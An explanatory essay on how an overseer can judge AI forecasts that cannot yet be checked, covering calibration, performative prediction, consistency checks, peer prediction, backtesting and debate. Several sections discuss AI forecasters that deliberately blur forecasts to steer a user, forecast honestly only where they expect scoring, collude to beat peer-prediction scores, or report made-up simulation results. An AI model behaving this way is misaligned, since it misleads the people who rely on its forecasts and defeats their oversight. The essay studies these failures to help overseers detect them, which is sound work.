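But a charlatan who is convinced that the treatment works thinks he has only a 25% chance of paying, so he expects to gain 15,000 and signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to a charlatan with certain beliefs. Such contracts can screen out people who know that they don't know, but not people who are overconfident.

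With an AI system, the penalty also has to fall on someone who minds paying it, so the ministry could offer these terms to the company that sells the forecasts. A refusal would be informative, but an acceptance might show only that the company believes its own claims about the forecasts.

### An informed forecaster with aims of its own

The best AI systems have beaten simple benchmarks too often for ignorance to be the main concern, at least on the questions people score. But an informed forecaster can still mislead by being vaguer than it needs to be.

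Suppose the official gets her forecasts from a grain trader who profits whenever she buys. The forecasting system can tell apart two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of a ban and the other with a 50% chance. She buys whenever the forecast is above 60%, because a needless purchase costs her 6 million and a ban she hasn't prepared for costs 4 million. With honest forecasts, she would buy half the time. If the system instead says 70% in every case, she always buys.

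A calibration test won't reveal this, because bans follow 70% of the 70% forecasts. Whenever the chance is really 50%, buying costs her 3 million on average and not buying would cost 2 million, so the vagueness costs her 1 million.

The Brier score does get worse. Honest forecasts would score

½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.17,

and saying 70% every time scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But a score of 0.21 reveals the loss only to someone who knows that 0.17 was attainable. To everyone else it looks like the score of an honest forecaster facing harder questions.

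In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study a forecaster that knows the true chances and a user who follows the forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test, and otherwise ignores them for a while. For processes whose statistical pattern is stable over time, they prove that the forecaster stays calibrated if and only if each forecast equals the average true chance of the cases that receive it. The forecaster can therefore merge cases with different true chances in any way it likes, as long as it reports their average.

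The trader's system can merge only some of the cases. If the true chances were 90% and 10%, forecasting 50% every time would stop the official from buying at all. The system would do better to merge all of the 90% cases with slightly fewer than 60% of the 10% cases and forecast their average chance, which is just above 60%. She would then buy in nearly 80% of cases instead of 50%. The system would forecast the remaining cases honestly at 10%. Its Brier score would be about 0.21, compared with 0.09 for honest forecasts.

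Jain and Perchet give the example of a financial website that wants people to stay on the page. A vague forecast keeps users looking for more information, while a precise one is good for the site's reputation. The site knows whether the market's chance of being in a good state is 5% or 95%. If the two incentives are suitably balanced, it does best by announcing 15% or 85% instead. In one case out of nine, it announces 85% when the chance is 5%, or 15% when the chance is 95%, which is just enough to make the good state occur as often as forecast.

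Calibration still gives the user some protection. The forecaster can't exaggerate, because too many of the events it gave 100% would then not happen. Jain and Perchet also show that someone who takes calibrated forecasts at face value does at least as well, in the long run, as she would by following any other fixed rule for responding to them. The official who always hears 70% loses the benefit of the forecaster's knowledge, but she is no worse off than if she knew only that bans follow in 70% of cases.

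People who go by past results without checking calibration are easier to mislead. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, a forecaster uses two signals, "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. The user learns from experience how to respond to each. Halfway through, the forecaster swaps the signals. From then on the event follows "low" 80% of the time, but the cumulative figure has risen only to 50% by the end. An official who looks at the last hundred forecasts separately would notice the swap much sooner than one who looks only at the running total.

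The best way to catch merging is to find someone who can tell the merged cases apart. A rival forecaster who honestly forecasts 90% and 50% would beat the trader's system by 0.04 in Brier score per question. With about 130 shared questions, she would have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was not luck. A private cue that separates the merged cases can also reveal the merging. Paying for accuracy helps too, but only if the 0.04 improvement is worth more to the trader than the extra purchases.

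### When the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules guarantee that honest forecasts earn the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to McCarthy in 1956 and notes that most work on scoring rules still makes it. The assumption often fails for public forecasts. If a trusted system announces that a ban on wheat exports is likely, merchants may start hoarding, and the minister may then ban exports in response.

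Suppose the official's ministry is negotiating a supply agreement with the neighbour. If the system publishes a 60% chance of success, both sides prepare seriously and the chance really is 60%. If it publishes 5%, they stop trying and the chance really is 5%. The system could therefore publish either forecast honestly. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so a system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would publish 5% and the agreement would probably fail. Such a system would choose the forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict, whether or not anybody wants that outcome. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts had been 40% and 95%, it would have published 95% and the agreement would probably have succeeded.

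A system trained only on past events has no such incentive, because its forecasts can't change those events. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for its score on events that its published forecasts have influenced.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For example, let the chance of an event be 20% plus half of whatever the system forecasts. The only honest forecast is 40%, since 20% + ½ × 40% = 40%. But if the system forecasts r, its expected Brier score works out at

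0.2 + 0.1r.

The forecaster scores best by forecasting 0%, even though the event then has a 20% chance of happening. Understating the chance makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which improves the forecaster's score more than the dishonesty hurts it.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no events, some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, if the forecast's influence is limited. These rules make the penalty for misreporting steep compared with the reward for predictability. One such rule, with higher scores now better, gives a score of e^(kr)(1 + k(1 − r)) if the event happens and e^(kr)(1 − kr) if it doesn't. In the same example, the best forecast is 40% plus 1/k. With k = 10 the system would forecast 50% when the chance was 45%, and with k = 100 it would forecast 41% when the chance was 40.5%. They also prove that no rule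 can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

Honesty alone doesn't determine which forecast the system should publish for the supply agreement, though, because both 5% and 60% are honest. The rule just described would favour 60%, but only because it gives higher scores to higher fixed points. Someone still has to make the policy choice between them.

Other proposals change the forecaster's incentives more directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that remove the reward for manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that treats the current state of the world as fixed and ignores its own influence when choosing a forecast. In the example above, such a forecaster might start at 0%, see that the chance is 20%, and change its forecast to match. That would raise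 the chance to 30%, and further revisions would take the forecast through 30% and 35% until it settled at 40%. With the supply agreement, the final forecast could depend on the starting one.

The official could also ask for probabilities that the system's forecasts can't influence. If published forecasts affect the agreement only by changing whether the ministers travel to the talks, then the chance of an agreement if they travel doesn't depend on what the system publishes. She could ask for that chance and for the chance if they stay at home. The system might still try to steer the ministers towards whichever case was easier to predict, but she would at least see how much the trip would change the chance of an agreement.

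### Accurate only where it expects a score

A system might forecast honestly when it expects to be scored and pursue other aims otherwise. Its errors would then be confined to questions it expected nobody to check, whereas ordinary failures on unfamiliar questions come from a lack of knowledge and can occur on scored questions too.

A system that misleads only on unscored questions would give exactly the same scored forecasts as one that is honest everywhere, so its record can't reveal the difference. If the official's odds are 20 to 1 that the system is honest everywhere, they should still be 20 to 1 after 5,000 excellent scored forecasts. The record does show what the system is able to do, so if it forecasts badly elsewhere, ignorance is a less likely explanation, and a motive or a misunderstanding is a more likely one.

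Tournament results can't show whether today's forecasters behave like this, because entrants know that every question is scored. A direct test would randomly assign questions to two groups, one presented as a tournament and the other as routine office work, with the same information supplied in both. The researchers would score every question without revealing that the routine ones were being scored. If the average Brier scores were really 0.10 and 0.15, they would need about 400 questions in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference would clear the system only for questions with similar stakes.

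The official can reduce the problem by making scored and unscored questions look alike. If she later scores a random tenth of the forecasts the ministry requests, and the system can't predict which tenth, any dishonest forecast might be scored. A random sample also gives her a fair estimate of the system's accuracy on the ministry's own questions, which no tournament can provide.

She would still miss rare dishonesty. If the system misreports one forecast in 500, perhaps the one with the most money at stake, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, one outcome would be weak evidence of whether the forecast was honest.

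She also cannot disguise a question that obviously will have no outcome to score. If the ministry's other questions show that it doesn't plan to offer a purchase contract, the system can infer that nobody will check its forecast of what a contract would do.

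## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

The ministry doesn't plan to offer the neighbour a purchase contract, so nobody will be able to score the system's forecast that a contract would cut the chance of a ban to 40%. The official can still check whether the forecast fits the system's other forecasts, compare it with other forecasters' answers, test the system on questions whose answers she can find out, or have a second AI system argue against the forecast. Each method catches only some errors.

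### Forecasts that contradict each other

The probabilities a system gives to related events must be consistent. The chances of a ban and of no ban must add up to 100%, and a ban followed by bread riots can't be more likely than a ban. If a system's forecasts break a rule like these, at least one of them is wrong. The official can check this without knowing anything about wheat.

Suppose the system gives a ban a 90% chance. In a separate chat, she asks how likely the neighbour is to get through September without a ban, and it answers 30%. Treat each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader who sells the system both tickets collects 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 and pays out 1, because exactly one of the two events will happen. The system loses 0.20 whatever the neighbour does. If the two forecasts had added up to less than 100%, the trader would have bought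 both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees the other side a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that a trader can construct one exactly when the forecasts violate a basic axiom of probability.

The size of this loss is a crude measure of the contradiction. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss 100% by ten points, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but 1% is a far stronger claim. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore measure a violation by the most that consistent forecasts could improve the logarithmic score whatever happens. For forecasts of 90% for a ban and 30% for no ban, the best replacements are about 82% and 18%. The total penalty over both questions then falls from 0.46 to 0.39 if a ban comes and from 3.51 to 3.44 if it doesn't,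 a gain of about 0.067 either way.

For forecasts of a for an event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed gain is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The gain is 0.010 for 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues ignore gains below 0.01 because a forecaster's answers vary a little from one run to the next.

The guarantee covers only the total. If a ban comes, 82% will have been a worse forecast of it than 90%. The official can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not which number to change.

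### How often AI forecasters contradict themselves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, in four ways. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and whether forecasts stayed the same when questions were reworded. They checked whether forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the 100-metre world record, did so from year to year. They also checked conditional forecasts against Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

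| Test | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the simple tests but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, so harder tests may still find errors after models pass the easy ones.

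Newer systems still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). In an example from Kotawala (2026), the forecasts for four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, are 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which add up to 250%.

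However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the questions. Filbry and colleagues put related questions to three models, either in separate chats or in a single one. In separate chats, the models broke the rules more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, because a model can make its later answers fit the earlier ones. An official should therefore use separate chats to test a system, and a single chat to get a set of numbers she can use together.

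A system can contradict itself and still be much better than its user. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns can't change who is winning, but in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In one position from a real game, Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that player made the move it had recommended. Such failures are rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

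A novice could spot these blunders but would still lose to Leela. Similarly, a contradiction gives the official reason to doubt the two forecasts involved, but not to go back to her own 30%.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues used ten consistency rules and two sets of questions to compare the consistency of a range of 2024 models with their Brier scores. The best predictor was violations of the rule for conditional forecasts, which requires the chance of P times the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of both. These violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Violations of the rule about opposites were a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, or 0.85 and 0.66 on a second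 measure of violations.

Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which doesn't test forecasting, also correlated with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38). On the betting measure, the ten rules together were therefore only a slightly better guide to accuracy than the exam.

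These correlations also compare one forecaster with another, so they give the official some help in choosing between two systems. They don't show whether a single system's consistent forecasts are more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

A set of forecasts can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Here are two sets that could lie behind the system's 90% and the official's 30%:

| Event | First set | Second set |
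|---|---|---|
| Poor harvest | 80% | 20% |
| Ban, if the harvest is poor | 95% | 70% |
| Ban, if the harvest is good | 70% | 20% |
| Poor harvest and a ban | 76% | 14% |
| Ban | 90% | 30% |
| No ban | 10% | 70% |

Nobody could make a sure profit from either set. If bans follow in 30% of cases like this one, the first set is badly wrong, but it passes every test.

A forecaster can even pass consistency tests without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that someone who always says 50% satisfies three of their ten rules. They expect it to be hard to satisfy many rules without a coherent picture of the world. But someone who treats every basic question as an independent coin toss, giving a 25% chance that two events both happen and a 75% chance that at least one does, also passes the tests on combined and conditional events.

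Removing the contradictions doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules the program used, but not reliably under other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues use an election to illustrate the difficulty. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest correction moves both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

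In one test, the smallest correction that removed every contradiction improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%. An untrained language model also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse. A small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them did best. It removed most of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%. An official who finds a contradiction should likewise compare the reasons for the two forecasts instead of splitting the difference.

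Consistency may become weaker evidence of accuracy as developers train for it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency tests could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

Researchers with access to the model can also check whether its answer matches its internal workings. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) probe models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. This might reveal information missing from a forecast, but it can't correct a mistake that is also inside the model. An official who buys forecasts from a company will usually see only the answers.

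What makes consistency checks valuable to her is that they work on forecasts that will never resolve. Suppose the system puts the overall chance of a ban at 90%, the chance of a ban after an offer of a contract at 40%, and the chance that the ministry makes an offer at 20%. Even if a ban were certain without an offer, the overall chance would be

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 100% = 88%.

The three forecasts can't all be right, and she can find this out in minutes. But in Paleka and colleagues' study, violations of this particular rule were a poor guide to a forecaster's overall accuracy (their correlation with the Brier score was only 0.20, and −0.11 on the betting measure). Perfectly consistent forecasts can also still be wrong about what a contract would cause.

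### Using other forecasters as the answer key

Other people's forecasts can be used to score a forecast before the outcome is known. The self-resolving markets described earlier pay participants for agreeing with a later, better-informed forecast. Ezra Karger, who helped design them, had earlier worked with other co-authors on a simpler method called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each person's score depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard on the question, the best way to predict that median is to forecast the outcome as accurately as possible.

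Scoring forecasts against another group's median would work for the question about the contract, because the median exists whether or not the ministry makes an offer. It can expose a careless or eccentric forecaster, but not an error that both groups share, and it discourages people from using private information. Suppose someone who has spoken to the trade minister thinks a ban is 60% likely but expects the other group's median to be 90%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09 for honestly reporting 60% and none for reporting 90%.

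Peer prediction is a related method that rewards a report for being informative about other people's reports. Suppose two AI systems study different sources, one reading shipping data and the other local newspapers, and each reports either "warning" or "calm". A ban is as likely as not, and each system's sources point the right way 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If both are honest, the second system reports "warning" half the time overall. When the first has reported "warning", the second does so in

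0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. The official scores the first system by how much its report raised the probability of the report that the second one actually made. If the reports match, it gets ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31, and if they differ, it gets ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. While the second system stays honest, the first can expect these average scores:

| What the first system reports | How often the reports match | Average score |
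|---|---|---|
| What its sources indicate | 68% | 0.07 |
| "Warning" every time | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what its sources indicate | 32% | −0.21 |

If the other system is honest, a system scores best by being honest too, and the scores can be calculated without knowing whether a ban came. But if both systems report "warning" every time, their reports always match and each gets 0.31, more than four times the honest average. The official can prevent this only if she notices the pattern and updates her probabilities. Once she expects the second system to report "warning" regardless, the first system's report no longer raises that probability, and its score falls to zero. The systems could also match too often without coordinating, if both relied on the same mistaken newspaper.

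### Can a weak judge catch a stronger deceiver?

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models' written answers. A third model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model is scored on the increase. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

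They then took a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size), trained it to give deceptive answers, and retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and was not given the right answers. The questions came from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law.

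Qiu and colleagues claim, surprisingly, that peer prediction resists deception better as the gap in ability between the expert and the other models grows. When they asked a model to grade answers directly, its grades were worse than random guesses if the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They explain that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely heavily on one model's answer to predict another's, so a misleading answer does more harm to the expert's predictions and gets a lower score.

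The detailed results only partly support this claim. One test measured how often a model's honest version outscored its deceptive version. With an expert of 360 million parameters, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher 80% of the time. The rate was the same with a 7-billion expert and a 1.5-billion model, but it fell to 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion expert and a 7-billion model. These results support the claim that a weak expert can work, but not that a wider gap always helps, and size is only a rough measure of ability.

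The method also works better in some subjects than others. Across mathematical topics, models' average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher accuracy tended to go with lower scores. None of the tests asked for the probability of a future event. A question about an export ban is probably more like the subjects where the method did badly than like mathematics.

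Collusion can also defeat the method. The proofs cover only the case where one participant is dishonest and the rest are honest. When Qiu and colleagues used four participants and an expert with 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. Honest answers fared better with a smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. An official who collects forecasts from four copies of the same system might face a similar problem even if none is dishonest, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

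### Testing a system on past events

She can also ask the system about events that have already happened and score its answers as forecasts. This is called backtesting, and it can produce hundreds of scores in an afternoon.

A system tested on past events may already have access to the answers. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A system that searches the web may find reports written after the event. Developers also train each new model on more recent data, which may include the outcomes of events that were still in the future when last year's model was trained.

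Leakage on a minority of questions can change which system scores better. Suppose a system's Brier score would be 0.20 without leakage, but the answers to a fifth of the questions have leaked and it scores zero on those. Its average will be 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, so it will appear more accurate than a system that scores 0.18 without leakage.

To guard against this, Yuan and colleagues used only questions released after the cutoff dates of the models they tested, filtered search results by the dates pages first appeared and were last updated, and blocked prediction market websites. Such precautions leave fewer usable questions each time a developer releases a new model.

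Hindsight can also affect which questions people ask. If someone writes questions from news articles, most of the answers will be "yes", because newspapers mainly report things that happened. A system could then score well just by giving high probabilities. Paleka and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model change important details in some questions, such as the names of people or organisations.

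A third source of error is choosing a method because it did well on the test questions. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) used results from 2024 to choose the best of several methods for each source of questions. On a question set from October 2025, this combination had a Brier score of 0.195, which was worse than the 0.188 scored by a single simple method based on how often similar things had happened before.

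Wang also tested a less flexible rule that ignored a question's source and chose a method based on a few features, such as how much historical data was available. With its settings fixed in 2024, the rule beat the simple method on the October set, scoring 0.185 against 0.188. Across 16 question sets from 2025, however, it did slightly worse, averaging 0.187 against 0.184, so an official who had seen only the October result would have chosen the less accurate method. A version that readjusted its settings before each set, using only questions that had already resolved, roughly matched the simple method.

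A clean backtest shows how well the system would have forecast in the past, which is useful if the present is similar. But it can't show what would have happened if a ministry had offered a contract in cases where it didn't.

### Early signs of distant events

For long-range questions, the official can score the system on shorter-term events that bear on the answer. Suppose she wants to know whether the neighbour will ban wheat exports at any time in the next ten years. The system gives a 30% chance that the neighbour's parliament will pass a law this year allowing bans by decree. It puts the ten-year chance of a ban at 70% if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't, which makes the overall forecast

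0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%.

By the end of the year she can score the 30%, but the long-range forecast depends just as much on the 70% and the 20%, which she can't score for a decade. Early signs can expose a system that misjudges what parliament will do this year, but not one that misjudges what such laws lead to. To catch that second error, she would need evidence from other countries that passed similar laws long enough ago for the effects to be known.

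She can also check whether the system's later forecasts match its earlier conditional ones. If the law passes and nothing else important changes, the ten-year forecast should rise from 35% to about 70%. If it rises only to 40%, either its forecasts are inconsistent or it has new information, and she can ask which.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

In a simulated world, researchers can observe what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose a country in a strategy game such as Freeciv sometimes closes its borders. Researchers could save the game at one point and replay it 1,000 times with a trade contract and 1,000 times without one. If the country closed its borders in 420 of the replays with the contract and 880 of those without it, the true chances would be about 42% and 88%, and the researchers could compare a system's forecasts with both.

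Replaying also removes most of the luck from scoring. Even a perfect forecast of 42% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on a single outcome. With 1,000 replays, researchers can directly measure how far a forecast was from 42%, so they need far fewer questions to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate.

Filbry and colleagues built a simpler artificial world to test how models respond to evidence. It contains eight fictional classes of protein, and a model has to identify a specimen by choosing experiments and updating its probabilities after each result. Because the model is given the exact rules of this world, the researchers can calculate the right probabilities and compare them with the model's.

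After a few experiments, models that answered without first reasoning step by step gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a perfect reasoner would have. Newer models with reasoning switched on came very close to the right probabilities. A harder version of the task required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output correctly identified this need but, when the model had no way to run code, gave made-up simulation results. When it could run code, it did about as well as the perfect reasoner.

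The official would learn from such a test whether the system can turn evidence into probabilities when it knows the rules. Real governments don't supply such rules, and a system that reasons perfectly about invented proteins may still misunderstand how trade ministers make decisions. A system that recognises a game as a test might also behave differently when it forecasts a real ban.

### Debate between AI systems

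In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each system is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to point out the other's mistakes. They hoped that a judge who could never find a flaw in an expert argument herself could recognise one when the opposing system pointed it out.

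In the explanations discussed earlier, a single system can leave out evidence against its conclusion. Debate addresses this weakness by adding an opponent. If the system mentions the neighbour's poor harvest but not its full warehouses, an opponent who knows about the warehouses will bring them up. On many factual questions, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can look up, such as the wording of a treaty.

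Disagreements about probability are harder to narrow in this way, because both sides may state only true facts and the judge still has to weigh them. Suppose the official starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. One side shows that the harvest failed, and the other that the minister has publicly promised not to impose a ban. If failed harvests are eight times as common before bans as at other times, and such promises half as common, the odds become

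3/7 × 8 × 1/2 = 12 to 7,

or 63%, assuming that the two facts are independent given the outcome. If she thinks failed harvests are 20 times as common before bans, she gets 81%. The debate has given her both facts, but her decision may depend on how much weight she gives to the harvest. She can ask the debaters to argue about that as well, and they may find past harvests and bans for her to count. When there are too few past cases, she has to rely on her own judgement or on theirs.

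In a debate about a 90% forecast of a ban, it would be better to have one system argue that the forecast is too high and the other that it is too low. If they argue instead over whether there will be a ban, neither has a reason to defend an intermediate probability such as 70%.

Success on factual questions therefore doesn't establish that debate improves forecasts. Researchers could test this on questions that will soon resolve by recording the judge's probability before and after each debate and comparing both with the AI system's original forecast. Improving on the judge's first guess wouldn't be enough to justify using debate instead of deferring. If the system's forecast of 90% was well calibrated and debate moves the judge from 30% to 63%, her forecast has improved, but she would have done better to defer.

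Two debaters with the same training may also overlook the same evidence, and they can't raise facts that neither of them knows. If the trade minister has told the official in confidence that he isn't planning a ban, she will have to raise that in the debate herself.

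## How much weight should an overseer give a forecast she cannot verify?

Even if these checks find nothing wrong with the forecast, the official still has two probabilities for the wheat ban, the system's 90% and her own 30%. How she should combine them depends mainly on how much of her evidence the system has already used.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose half of all cases like this one end in a ban, and both forecasts are calibrated. If the official's evidence is independent of the system's given the outcome, she can multiply the odds. The system's 90% is odds of 9 to 1 and her 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so the combined odds are

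9 × 3/7 = 27 to 7,

or 79%. If the system has already used everything she knows, the answer stays at 90%. The simple average, 60%, is wrong in both cases.

When the base rate isn't 50%, she also has to divide by the base rate's odds, because both forecasts include them and multiplying would count them twice. Suppose only 10% of such cases end in a ban, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her 30% is above that base rate, so her evidence points towards a ban. Multiplying the system's odds of 9 by her odds of 3/7 and dividing by 1/9 gives about 35 to 1, or a probability of 97%, which is higher than either forecast. Before she treats her lower number as a reason to doubt the system, she should check whether her evidence moved her up or down from the base rate.

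*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independent evidence can add. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI flagged the patient after reading the same X-ray as the doctor, its flag might add almost nothing.

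To see what is at stake for the official, suppose that half of the events she forecasts happen, the system always says 90% or 10%, and she always says 70% or 30%. Both are calibrated. These are the Brier scores for four ways of using the forecasts:

| Method | Her evidence is independent | The system has all her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Her own forecast | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| The system's forecast | 0.090 | 0.090 |
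| Simple average | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Multiplied odds | 0.084 | 0.095 |

Deferring is close to the best method in both columns. Multiplying the odds does 0.006 better than deferring if her evidence is independent and 0.005 worse if the system already has that evidence. Averaging does worse than deferring in both cases.

Before any question resolves, she can investigate which column applies by counting how often the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%. They will do so on 34% of questions if her evidence is independent of the system's, and on 25% if the system has all her evidence. About 200 questions would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. This method requires her to know how accurate both forecasters are, since she will also disagree with the system more often if she is less accurate than she thinks.

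### Weighting by the size of the errors

Partial overlap is easiest to analyse for forecasts of quantities, such as the size of the neighbour's harvest. Let s_A and s_H be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the AI's and the human's errors, and c the correlation between them. If neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the human's estimate a weight of

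(s_A² − c·s_A·s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2c·s_A·s_H).

According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, this method goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969.

Suppose the system forecasts a harvest of 8 million tonnes and the official forecasts 6 million. The system's errors are typically 1 million tonnes and hers are 2 million. If their errors are uncorrelated, her forecast should get a weight of 20%, which makes the combined forecast 7.6 million and reduces the typical error to 0.89 million. At a correlation of 0.25, her weight falls to 12.5% and the typical error is 0.97 million, barely better than the system's own. At a correlation of 0.5, her forecast should get no weight. A simple average of the two forecasts would be worse than using the system's alone at any correlation from 0 to 0.5, because its typical error rises from 1.12 million tonnes to 1.32 million over that range.

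A model that Amin and colleagues use helps explain why the weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.5. In it, each forecaster averages a number of equally good clues. If the system has 16 clues and the official has four, her errors will typically be twice as large as the system's. If none of her clues are among its 16, their errors are uncorrelated and her forecast should get a weight of 4/20, or 20%. If all four are among its 16, the correlation is exactly 0.5 and her forecast should get no weight, because it adds no information.

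Above 0.5, the formula gives her forecast a negative weight, so she should adjust the system's estimate away from her own. That can be right if, for instance, both forecasters believed the same false rumour and she overreacted to it more. But she would need a long record to justify the adjustment.

She would need a long record to use the formula. If she observes a correlation of 0.25 over 50 resolved forecasts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5, and the right weight anywhere from 20% to zero. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that weights estimated from data can vary so much that they are often further from the best weights than the equal weights of a simple average. *Forecast combinations* likewise reports that simple averages are hard to beat, but adds that including inaccurate forecasts can make an average worse. The official can't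 rely on a simple average when the other forecaster is much better than she is. She will usually learn more by asking where her clues came from than by estimating a correlation.

People often give an AI's forecast the wrong weight because they treat it as independent of evidence they share with it. Amin and colleagues study someone who makes only this mistake and otherwise knows how reliable each source is. If she allowed for the overlap, seeing the AI's forecast could never make her less accurate on average. Because she ignores the overlap, the AI alone does better than she does with its help once its evidence is sufficiently more informative than hers. If her own evidence is as informative as her background knowledge and she already has 45% of the AI's clues, their formula puts that threshold at about one and a half times as informative.

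They also argue that as an AI improves while drawing on the same pool of information, the share of its clues that a person already has stays about the same, but the share of the person's clues that the AI has goes up. Suppose the AI can reach 100 clues, and the official has ten of them. If the AI uses 20 at random, it will have about two of hers, and if it uses 80, about eight. Each better model is therefore a reason for her to give her own estimate less weight, unless she keeps finding clues the AI can't reach.

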